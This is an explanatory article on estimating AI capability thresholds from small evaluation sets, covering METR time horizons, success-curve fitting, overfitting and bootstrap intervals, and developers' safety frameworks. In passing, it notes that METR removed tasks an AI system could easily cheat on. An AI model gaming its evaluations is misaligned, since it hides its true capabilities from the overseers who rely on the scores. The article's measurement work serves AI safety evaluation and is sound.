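# Estimating AI capability thresholds from small evaluation sets

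## What a capability threshold is, and why small test sets mislead

The term "capability threshold" has two main uses. It can mean the difficulty at which one AI system's success rate falls to a stated level, such as 50%, or the test score above which AI systems start to do something of concern, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help. AI developers use thresholds to decide when they must add safeguards, and their frameworks have become a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

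Analysts often estimate a threshold from only a few hundred tasks or a dozen AI systems. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks and systems happened to be in the set, and on how many ways of interpreting the results the analyst tried before choosing one.

### The table behind every evaluation

In their textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025), Truong and Koyejo reduce all AI evaluation to the response matrix. This is a table with AI systems along one side and tasks along the other, and each cell records how one system did on one task.

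| Task (human working time) | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing software test (10 minutes) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Write a data-cleaning script (45 minutes) | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Find a flaw in a web server (3 hours) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Train a small image classifier (6 hours) | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Write a working exploit (16 hours) | fail | fail | fail | fail |
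| **Tasks passed** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Outcome: completes a simulated network attack** | no | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row shows the yes-or-no outcome to be predicted. Systems B and C have the same score, but only C completed the attack, so no cut-off score classifies all four systems correctly.

Real tables are messier. The evaluation group METR runs each AI system six times on every task, so each cell holds a proportion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs give a more precise success rate for each task, but they don't add tasks. Some cells are also empty. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Truong and Koyejo count 88.8% of the cells as filled,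 because older AI systems attempted only the earlier problems. Counting systems also takes care, because several entrants in a table can share one language model. The table for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has 134 entrants and 500 tasks, but each entrant is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps.

A pass or a fail also doesn't directly show whether a model has a capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what capability is. They compared scores on the original wording of test questions with average scores over many rewordings, for seven open-source language models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically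 from the average, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Three different questions

An analyst reads down a single column to estimate how hard a task one AI system can do. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Analysts can choose a different success rate. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, gives 10% as an example, which suits a setting where even occasional success is dangerous. The sample here consists of tasks, so testing twenty more AI systems would do almost nothing to make the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise.

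Estimating the score at which AI systems begin to show an outcome means comparing the columns, so the sample consists of AI systems rather than tasks, and the invented table has only four. A thousand extra tasks would make each system's score more precise but would not add any systems. David Duvenaud, who worked with a team at Anthropic on tests for dangerous capabilities, recounts in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024) that the team tried to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability. The combinations "just became really a big mess", and the team felt unable to defend them. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Placing a threshold on one score requires AI systems on both sides of it, but to place thresholds on three scores at once, an analyst needs systems that are strong on some and weak on others, and there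 are few of those.

The remaining question is whether an AI system has passed a mark that a company set in advance in a policy. The company chooses the mark, so only the AI system's position relative to it has to be estimated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, sets such a mark for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat it as passed if its AI systems could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research brings a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It defines that acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of AI systems without significant AI help. A footnote gives the example of a normal year that brings a threefold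 increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double that rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain.

The threshold is a number, but no single test produces a figure to compare with it, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed it. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing an estimate by METR from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. That estimate concerned a later internal AI system, and Anthropic's threshold is based on faster progress rather than more productive researchers, so the estimate may not be directly comparable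 with the threshold. Even if it were, an estimate of 1.9 with a range reaching 3 could not establish whether the true factor was above or below the threshold of 2.

Other developers draw their marks with more or less precision:

- xAI's framework of 2025 had literal numbers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, quotes two of them: a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test named MASK, and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries. The post's author thought that meeting them was little evidence of safety. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) makes the final decision "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".
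- OpenAI describes its marks in words. An AI system reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, in the summary by Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a system at that level needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra system had reached it, and on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that it had. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.
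- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which serve to give warning before an AI system reaches a critical level. If a system trips an alert and Google judges it still far from the critical level, the company may update the alert threshold.

Google's provision may be sensible risk management, but when a company can move a mark after seeing the result, the analyst can't treat that mark as fixed in advance and has to account for the company's choice in the statistics.

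### Why the sets stay small

Someone has to write each task, check that the scoring works and, if difficulty is measured by human working time, find out how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used 170 tasks to estimate METR's original time horizons. By January 2026 METR had 228 tasks, having added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI system could easily cheat.

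Timing people on the tasks is the costly part. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a failed attempt costs money and adds nothing to the mean. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that METR expects to take a person eight hours or more, 5 had measured human times and the rest had estimates. Having three people complete each of the other 26, at a minimum of eight hours each, would take 624 hours of specialist work, not counting failed attempts.

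Those long tasks matter most for the strongest AI systems, which pass nearly everything shorter. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. When METR moved from its old set to its new one, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

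AI systems are even scarcer. Few companies train frontier systems, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier systems on the new tasks, partly because developers had withdrawn some from public use. The systems that remain are often closely related. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying AI system with different safeguards, so two columns of results for them would provide little more information than one.

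### What a small sample does to a fitted rule

Suppose an analyst has ten AI systems, five of which completed a simulated network attack. The analyst also has their scores on twenty benchmarks and wants a rule of the form "systems above this score complete the attack". Suppose also that none of the benchmark scores is related to success at the attack.

For each benchmark the analyst ranks the ten systems by score and picks the cut-off that classifies the most of them correctly. Five successes and five failures can fall in 252 different orders, all equally likely if the benchmark is irrelevant. Ten of those orders allow a cut-off with at most one mistake, so a single useless benchmark has a 10/252 chance, about 4%, of getting nine or more systems right. With twenty independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one of them does so is

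1 − (1 − 10/252)^20 ≈ 0.56.

The analyst is therefore more likely than not to find a rule that looks at least 90% accurate. On new AI systems, half of which complete the attack, the same rule would be right half the time.

The analyst has overfitted the rule by treating chance features of the sample as if they would recur in new data. The rule's accuracy on the ten original systems is its apparent performance. Optimism is the apparent performance minus the expected performance on new data from the same source. The figures below are averages over all the possible sets of scores, for the example and for a sample ten times as large.

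| Sample, half with the outcome | Apparent accuracy, one benchmark | Apparent accuracy, best of twenty | Expected accuracy on new systems | Optimism, best of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI systems | 65% | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| 100 AI systems | 56% | 63% | 50% | 13 points |

With ten systems, choosing the cut-off accounts for about 15 points of the optimism, and choosing among the benchmarks accounts for the other 21. Real benchmarks would produce less optimism than this example, but still some. Their scores tend to rise and fall together, so twenty of them offer fewer independent chances of a lucky fit, and most carry some information about what an AI system can do.

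An analyst can check how a rule would perform on new data through internal or external validation. Internal validation reuses the original sample. For example, the analyst might set aside a few of the ten systems, repeat the whole search over benchmarks and cut-offs on the others, and test the resulting rule on those set aside. External validation applies the chosen benchmark and cut-off, unchanged, to AI systems that weren't used to choose them. When the question is how hard a task one AI system can do, both procedures use tasks instead of systems.

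Most of this vocabulary comes from clinical prediction modelling, a branch of medical statistics that estimates a patient's risk of disease or death from things like age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A hospital might have records of 400 patients, of whom 30 developed the disease, with 50 measurements on each. The 30 cases limit what anyone can learn, much as the five successful attackers do above, and with 50 candidate predictors, some will fit those cases by luck. Because doctors act on the predictions, statisticians had good reason to work out how far to trust them. Their task was easier than testing AI systems in one way, because a hospital's next patients usually resemble its last ones, whereas developers build each new AI system to be stronger than those before it.

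## Fitting a success curve and reading off the threshold

To estimate how difficult a task an AI system can complete, analysts fit a success curve, which gives the system's probability of completing a task at each level of difficulty. They then read off the threshold, which is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR calculates its time horizons this way. It publishes the results of each run, and both METR and outside researchers have refitted them with other curves. For the strongest AI systems, the thresholds from these curves differ by several hours.

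### From passes and failures to a curve

METR's 228 tasks come from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR counts every run as a pass or a fail, and when a task produces a graded score, it sets the pass mark from human performance. On RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

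For each AI system METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. If t is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit has two unknowns: h, which is a length of time, and the slope b, which sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

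p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b

With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, while with a slope of 0.6 it divides them by only about 1.5. Only ratios of lengths matter, so the odds fall by the same factor between one hour and two as between ten hours and twenty.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of h and b that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, because models tend to pass or fail similar tasks together.

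Five results are enough to fit a curve, but the curve won't be reliable. In the previous section's invented table, System B passed tasks of 10 minutes, 45 minutes and 6 hours and failed tasks of 3 and 16 hours. Its best-fitting curve has an h of about 4 hours and a slope of about 1.3. System D passed every task up to 6 hours and failed the 16-hour task. A curve that drops vertically anywhere between those two lengths fits its results perfectly, so the data don't determine a single threshold.

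### Thresholds at different success rates

To find the task length at which the success rate is p, solve the odds equation for t:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

At 50% success, the term in brackets equals 1, so the threshold is h whatever the slope. At 80% success, the term equals 1/4, so the threshold is h × (1/4)^(1/b). The table applies the formula to two AI systems that both have an h of 120 minutes.

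| Success rate | Threshold if b = 1 | Threshold if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 hours | 78 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 73 seconds | 3 seconds |

Two systems with the same time horizon can therefore have quite different success rates on short tasks and on long ones. Real slopes cover about this range. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and estimated an h of 664 minutes and a slope of about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, and an h of 218 minutes and a slope of about 1 for Gemini 3 Pro. By these estimates, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% threshold is about three times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its 80% threshold is only a little longer, at 68 minutes compared with 55.

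The further the chosen success rate is from 50%, the more the estimated threshold depends on the slope and on the assumption that the curve is logistic. With a slope of 0.6, the 10% level that Irregular gave as an example puts the threshold at 78 hours, far beyond METR's longest task. METR declines to publish a 99% threshold because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

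### Why the curves slope gently

Pharmacologists solve the same problem when they estimate a drug's median effective dose, the dose at which half of the subjects respond. They give different doses to different groups, count the responses, and fit an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the dose. The median effective dose corresponds to h, except that the drug's curve rises with dose, while an AI system's curve falls with task length. Even if each subject responds quite predictably above a certain dose, the curve for the whole group is shallow when that dose varies widely between subjects.

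In METR's data, an AI system's repeated runs on a task usually all pass or all fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that this would happen in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs if task length alone determined the chance of success. The observed figure is 83%. So a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't.

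The difference matters to anyone who needs an AI system to succeed several times in a row. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and runs were independent, each run would need an 84% success rate for four in a row to succeed half the time. With a slope of 1 or less, the threshold for 84% success is less than a fifth of h. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao reports, fitted the four-run threshold directly and found it only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. This suggests that an AI system that has done a task once is much more likely to do it again than the success curve alone would suggest.

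*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simpler curve than METR's, with one unknown per system and no slope to fit. It assumes that an AI system runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate would then halve with every additional h of task length, and the 80% threshold would be 0.32 times h. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% thresholds four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk per minute must fall as a task goes on.

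Zhao shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose some kinds of task carry a high constant risk of failure per minute and others a low one. Success on the high-risk kind becomes rare beyond short lengths, so the successes at longer lengths come mainly from the low-risk kind. The combined curve therefore flattens as though the risk were falling, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less can arise in this way, and 19 of the 20 AI systems in Zhao's analysis of METR's current data have such slopes.

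Repeated runs offer some evidence on this question because they help separate differences between tasks from chance within a task. Zhao used them and found no AI system for which the data supported a falling risk. For five leading systems in METR's older data, the results were evidence against both a constant and a falling risk. These findings depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. When estimating a threshold, it is safest to read the curve as the average success rate over the tasks of each length that METR happened to collect.

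### When AI systems fail easy tasks

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical signals, fit similar curves to how often an observer detects a faint light or sound. They have long had to deal with observers who blink or press the wrong button and so miss a signal that anyone could detect. The formula in Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, allows for this:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

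Here F is an S-shaped curve that rises with the strength of the signal, x. The guess rate γ is the chance of a correct answer with no signal. The lapse rate λ is the chance of an error unrelated to the signal. With a lapse rate of 2%, the curve levels off at 98% however bright the light. *The psychometric function* (2001), a companion paper by the same two researchers, used simulations to show that ignoring lapses can seriously bias the estimates.

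METR's standard curve includes neither a guess rate nor a lapse rate. Guessing matters little, because only some of the very short tasks are multiple choice, and the 25% chance of guessing correctly affects only the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lapses matter more, because maximum likelihood penalises each result by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds a penalty of 0.69 if the curve gave a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 if it gave 99.9%. A shallower curve avoids those large penalties by predicting lower success rates on easy tasks, but the same slope also affects its predictions for hard tasks.

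If System B had also failed the 10-minute task, the best-fitting curve would show success becoming slightly more likely as tasks got longer, and there would be no meaningful threshold to read off.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried the reverse on real data by changing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% threshold fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% threshold almost doubled, to more than two hours. With no failures on these short tasks, the fitted curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply. By the threshold formula, its slope must have risen from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

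Barry saw a large fall in the 50% threshold only for Claude Opus 4.6. That system passed so many of the longest tasks that few failures remained to determine the curve's position, so results on 10-minute tasks influenced an estimate of 12 hours. This problem is much smaller for AI systems that fail many of the longer tasks.

An obvious remedy is to add a lapse rate to the curve and estimate it along with h and b. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, this fails unless the data include many trials so easy that only a lapse could cause an error. Other trials provide almost no information about the lapse rate. Barry instead fixed the rate by capping the probability of success at 99.5%, a choice based loosely on research estimating that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks.

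Errors in the human times can flatten the curve too. If some tasks recorded as four hours really take one hour and others take ten, passes and failures mix at every recorded length. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates METR uses when it has no timings fall within a factor of 4. The longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

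To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how the threshold moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% threshold of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the resulting thresholds ranged from unchanged to 150% higher. Zhao also shows that the procedure can over-correct, depending on how the errors arose.

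### Competing curves

Barry fitted about a dozen alternatives to METR's standard curve. Besides the 99.5% ceiling, they included:

- **One slope for all systems.** Each AI system keeps its own h, but all share a single b.
- **A thick-tailed curve.** The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. Where a logistic curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, a Cauchy curve with the same h and b gives about 95%, so an occasional failure on an easy task does less damage to the fit.
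- **A Weibull curve.** This comes from the study of survival times and extends Ord's constant-risk curve by allowing the combined risk to rise or fall with task length.
- **Squared error in place of maximum likelihood.** The curve stays logistic, but the cost of a confident wrong prediction can't exceed 1.
- **Local averages.** These methods assume no formula and estimate the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length.

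The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 under four of the curves. The uncorrected thresholds are calculated from the corrected figures and percentage changes that METR published.

| Curve | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | 50% threshold, corrected for errors in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic, separate slopes, 99.5% ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes | 7 h 4 min |
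| Logistic, one slope for all | 8 hours | 96 minutes | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 6 h 49 min |

The ceiling has surprisingly little effect, given that removing the early failures cut the threshold to 9 hours. Either Claude Opus 4.6 lapses more than once in 200 attempts, or some of the tasks under 15 minutes are harder for AI systems than their length suggests. Sharing one slope has a larger effect. The shared slope is about 0.84, steeper than the 0.6 fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 alone, so the model's 50% threshold falls and its 80% threshold rises.

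The 50% thresholds from all of Barry's reasonable fits for this system varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% thresholds by a factor of 2. Nearly all of them lie inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the choice of curve adds less uncertainty than the choice of tasks. But fits can disagree substantially and still fall inside an interval that wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2. Zhao's fit, which uses the same kind of curve but prepares the data somewhat differently, reverses the order, with GPT-5.2 at 1,029 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 664.

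Local averages don't assume a particular curve shape, but they can fail to produce a threshold. When Barry added noise to the human times, some locally fitted curves never crossed 50%. Near the end of the task set, there are too few results to average.

### Predicting task families left out of the fit

To guard against overfitting, Barry compared the curves by cross-validation, which a later section explains. This meant leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining families and scoring its predictions for the one left out. The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best on both squared error and the logarithmic penalty described above. Most of the other logistic curves, the Weibull curve and one of the local methods did nearly as well.

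Barry had first tried pulling each system's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal. (METR had previously pulled the slopes towards zero by mistake, as discussed in the section on penalised regression.) AI systems may well differ in how steeply their success falls off, but with 228 tasks, the estimates of separate slopes are so noisy that using them makes predictions worse.

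A shared slope fixes every system's 80% threshold at the same fraction of its 50% threshold, about a fifth in METR's data, so AI systems rank the same at every success rate. The thresholds therefore can't show that a system is unusually reliable. The contrast drawn earlier between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would disappear, though Barry's result suggests that much of it could be noise. For a set of a few hundred tasks, the shared slope is the better default, and separate slopes are worth fitting only as a check.

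Nguyen and Fithian used the shared-slope curve as their baseline. They took 26 AI systems, split METR's 79 task families into five groups, and predicted each group from the other four. Two of their four scores were Barry's, and the other two measure errors in the threshold itself. At the 50% level, a failure on a task shorter than the threshold counts as much against the curve as a success on a task longer than it. At the 80% level, the failure counts four times as much as the success. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, and the shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12 comparisons.

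Their own two models beat the shared slope on all 12. Model 1 keeps the shared slope but drops the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Each AI system has its own ability, α, but all systems share β and the function f. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of short joined pieces, and it can rise or level off but never fall. Barry also tried splines but fitted a separate one to each system, which Nguyen and Fithian think is probably why they did badly. A shared spline uses the results of all 26 systems to estimate how human time relates to difficulty.

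Model 2 applies item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the students' answers. METR uses a simpler, related method that sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of estimating the difficulty. This lets METR estimate each AI system's ability independently of the others and express the result in minutes of human time rather than abstract units, but it treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard.

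Nguyen and Fithian's second model adds back the differences between tasks. A task's difficulty is the spline's prediction from its human time, plus adjustments for its family and for the task itself. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree, so an AI system's sixth run on the same task counts for less than its first run on a new one.

To get a threshold from Model 2, the analyst has to average the success rate over the spread of task difficulties at each length. Suppose an AI system succeeds 95% of the time on half of all 30-minute tasks and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 67.5%, but it would succeed 78% of the time on a task halfway between the two difficulties on the log-odds scale. Using the success rate on that middle task instead of the average would make the 80% threshold look longer than it is. The two approaches give nearly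 the same 50% threshold, because the effects of easier and harder tasks roughly cancel there.

The improvement over the shared slope came largely from AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly contemporaries of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference in score was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the three fitted curves were nearly identical. An analyst who cares only about the newest AI systems would gain little accuracy from the more elaborate models.

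### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Unlike a straight line, the spline shows that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

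How METR timed people may be part of the reason. METR's staff watched recordings of people attempting tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that, on many tasks, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. That overhead lengthens a task without making it much harder for an AI system. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also notes a sudden drop in success between tasks shorter and longer than a minute. The two groups come from different collections, and METR timed them differently. Its own employees did the shortest tasks in a purpose-built web application, while outside contractors did most of the longer ones.

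Where the curve is flat, small errors in the success rate shift the threshold a lot. If the slope near the threshold is 1, an error of 5 percentage points shifts the 50% threshold by about 22%. If the slope is 0.2, the same error shifts it by a factor of 2.7. For some of the systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals show how much the estimate would vary with different tasks if the logistic curve were right, but they don't include the error from using a curve of the wrong shape.

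Model 2's ability estimates for the AI systems match METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996) once both are on the same scale. METR's straight-line method therefore ranks and spaces the systems much as a direct measure of ability would. The horizons it gives in minutes are less reliable, at least for systems whose horizons fall in the flat stretch.

No one knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond the longest tasks. METR's task set stops at 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has labelled any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that new, longer tasks would continue the straight line. If difficulty levels off after a day of human work, a modest gain in ability could raise an AI system's horizon from 30 hours to several weeks. Much larger gains might barely change the estimate if difficulty rises more steeply instead.

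## Putting an interval round the threshold

A fitted curve gives one figure for the threshold, but a different set of tasks would have given a different one. Analysts express this uncertainty as an interval, usually at the 95% level. If the method for calculating the interval is sound, 95% of the intervals it produces over many new sets of tasks will contain the true threshold. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage.

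METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Even this wide interval doesn't account for any error in the human task times.

### How many observations there really are

Suppose an AI system attempts each of METR's 228 tasks six times, which gives 1,368 results. Standard formulas for error bars would treat these as 1,368 independent pieces of evidence, which is far too many. All the runs on a task agree in 83% of cases (see the previous section), compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, so once a system has passed a task twice, a third pass adds little information.

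Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If n results come in groups of m, and any two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.7, the 1,368 runs give about as much information as 304 independent ones. Doing sixty runs per task instead of six would raise that figure only to 323, while adding 228 unrelated tasks with six runs each would double it to 608.

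The same formula applies to tasks that share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. The correlation between problems from one template was 0.74, so by the formula, 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems. In repeated draws, scores from ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template.

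Tasks that share a source aren't always so alike. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, but differences between repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random. Much of the repository effect came from some repositories having harder tasks. A success curve already allows for difficulty, as far as task length measures it, so a threshold's precision depends on the correlation that remains among tasks of similar length.

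METR sorts its tasks into 79 families of between one and 20 tasks each. When it fits the curve, it uses one success rate per task, so extra runs don't give a task more weight. It then weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as four tasks. The design effect gives the same answer if the correlation within that family is 0.2. For a family of four, which counts as two tasks, the correlation would have to be one third.

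The weighting is a compromise between giving every task equal weight, which gives the success rate on a task picked at random from the set, and giving every family equal weight, which gives the rate on a task from a family picked at random. The choice makes little difference in METR's data, since dropping the weights altogether changed the thresholds by less than 10%.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

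METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the collection of a new task set by drawing repeatedly from the old one. For each AI system, the steps are:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79, with replacement. On average about 37% of the families are missing from a draw, and others appear more than once.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family contains, again with replacement.
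3. For each drawn task, draw from its runs in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the threshold.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 10,000 repetitions. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded thresholds.

The order of the steps matters. An analyst who resampled only the runs would keep the same 228 tasks in every repetition, and since most tasks give the same result on every run, the threshold would barely move. Such an interval answers a narrow question, namely how much the estimate would change if the AI system attempted exactly these tasks again. Resampling families first shows how much it would change with other families of the same general kind. (A later section uses the bootstrap for a different job, correcting optimism.)

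The method needs a reasonable number of families. Qiu checked bootstraps that resampled whole sources, using intervals that should have covered the true score 95% of the time.

| Sources in the sample | Problems from each | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
| 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 5 | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 10 | 82% |
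| 2 repositories | 20 | 53% |
| 1 repository | 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample contains the same source, so the bootstrap cannot estimate how sources differ. To correct for this, Qiu estimated the correlation from other data, such as earlier AI systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For average success rates, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples.

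METR's 79 families are enough by this standard, but some analyses have fewer. In METR's older data, according to Zhao, the number of families available for a single AI system ranged from 5 to 49.

A bootstrap over families also doesn't account for dependence between families. In METR's research note on modelling assumptions, Barry removed the 34 public tasks, 15% of the set, and the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other AI systems' thresholds moved by 5–10%. The fall came almost entirely from the RE-Bench research problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry noted that Claude Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems, which these are. METR labels each of the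 four as a separate family, so the bootstrap treats them as four independent successes, even though one strength may explain them all.

Errors in the thresholds of different AI systems also tend to be correlated. If the two-hour tasks in the set are easy for their length, every system's threshold comes out too long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* therefore reports the trend over time with more confidence than any one threshold. It estimates a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, which is far narrower in relative terms than the intervals for single systems.

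METR resamples separately for each AI system, so overlap between two published intervals doesn't show whether the systems differ. A better method is to draw one set of tasks, refit both curves to it, record the ratio of the two thresholds, and repeat. Luck in the choice of tasks then largely cancels out, leaving the uncertainty about the difference between the systems.

### Why the interval is lopsided

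METR's lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is less than half the estimate, while its upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Part of the reason is that the threshold is a ratio. With t in hours, the logistic curve is

log odds of success = a − b × log t

where a is the log odds of success on a one-hour task and b is the slope. The log odds are zero at 50% success, so

log h = a / b

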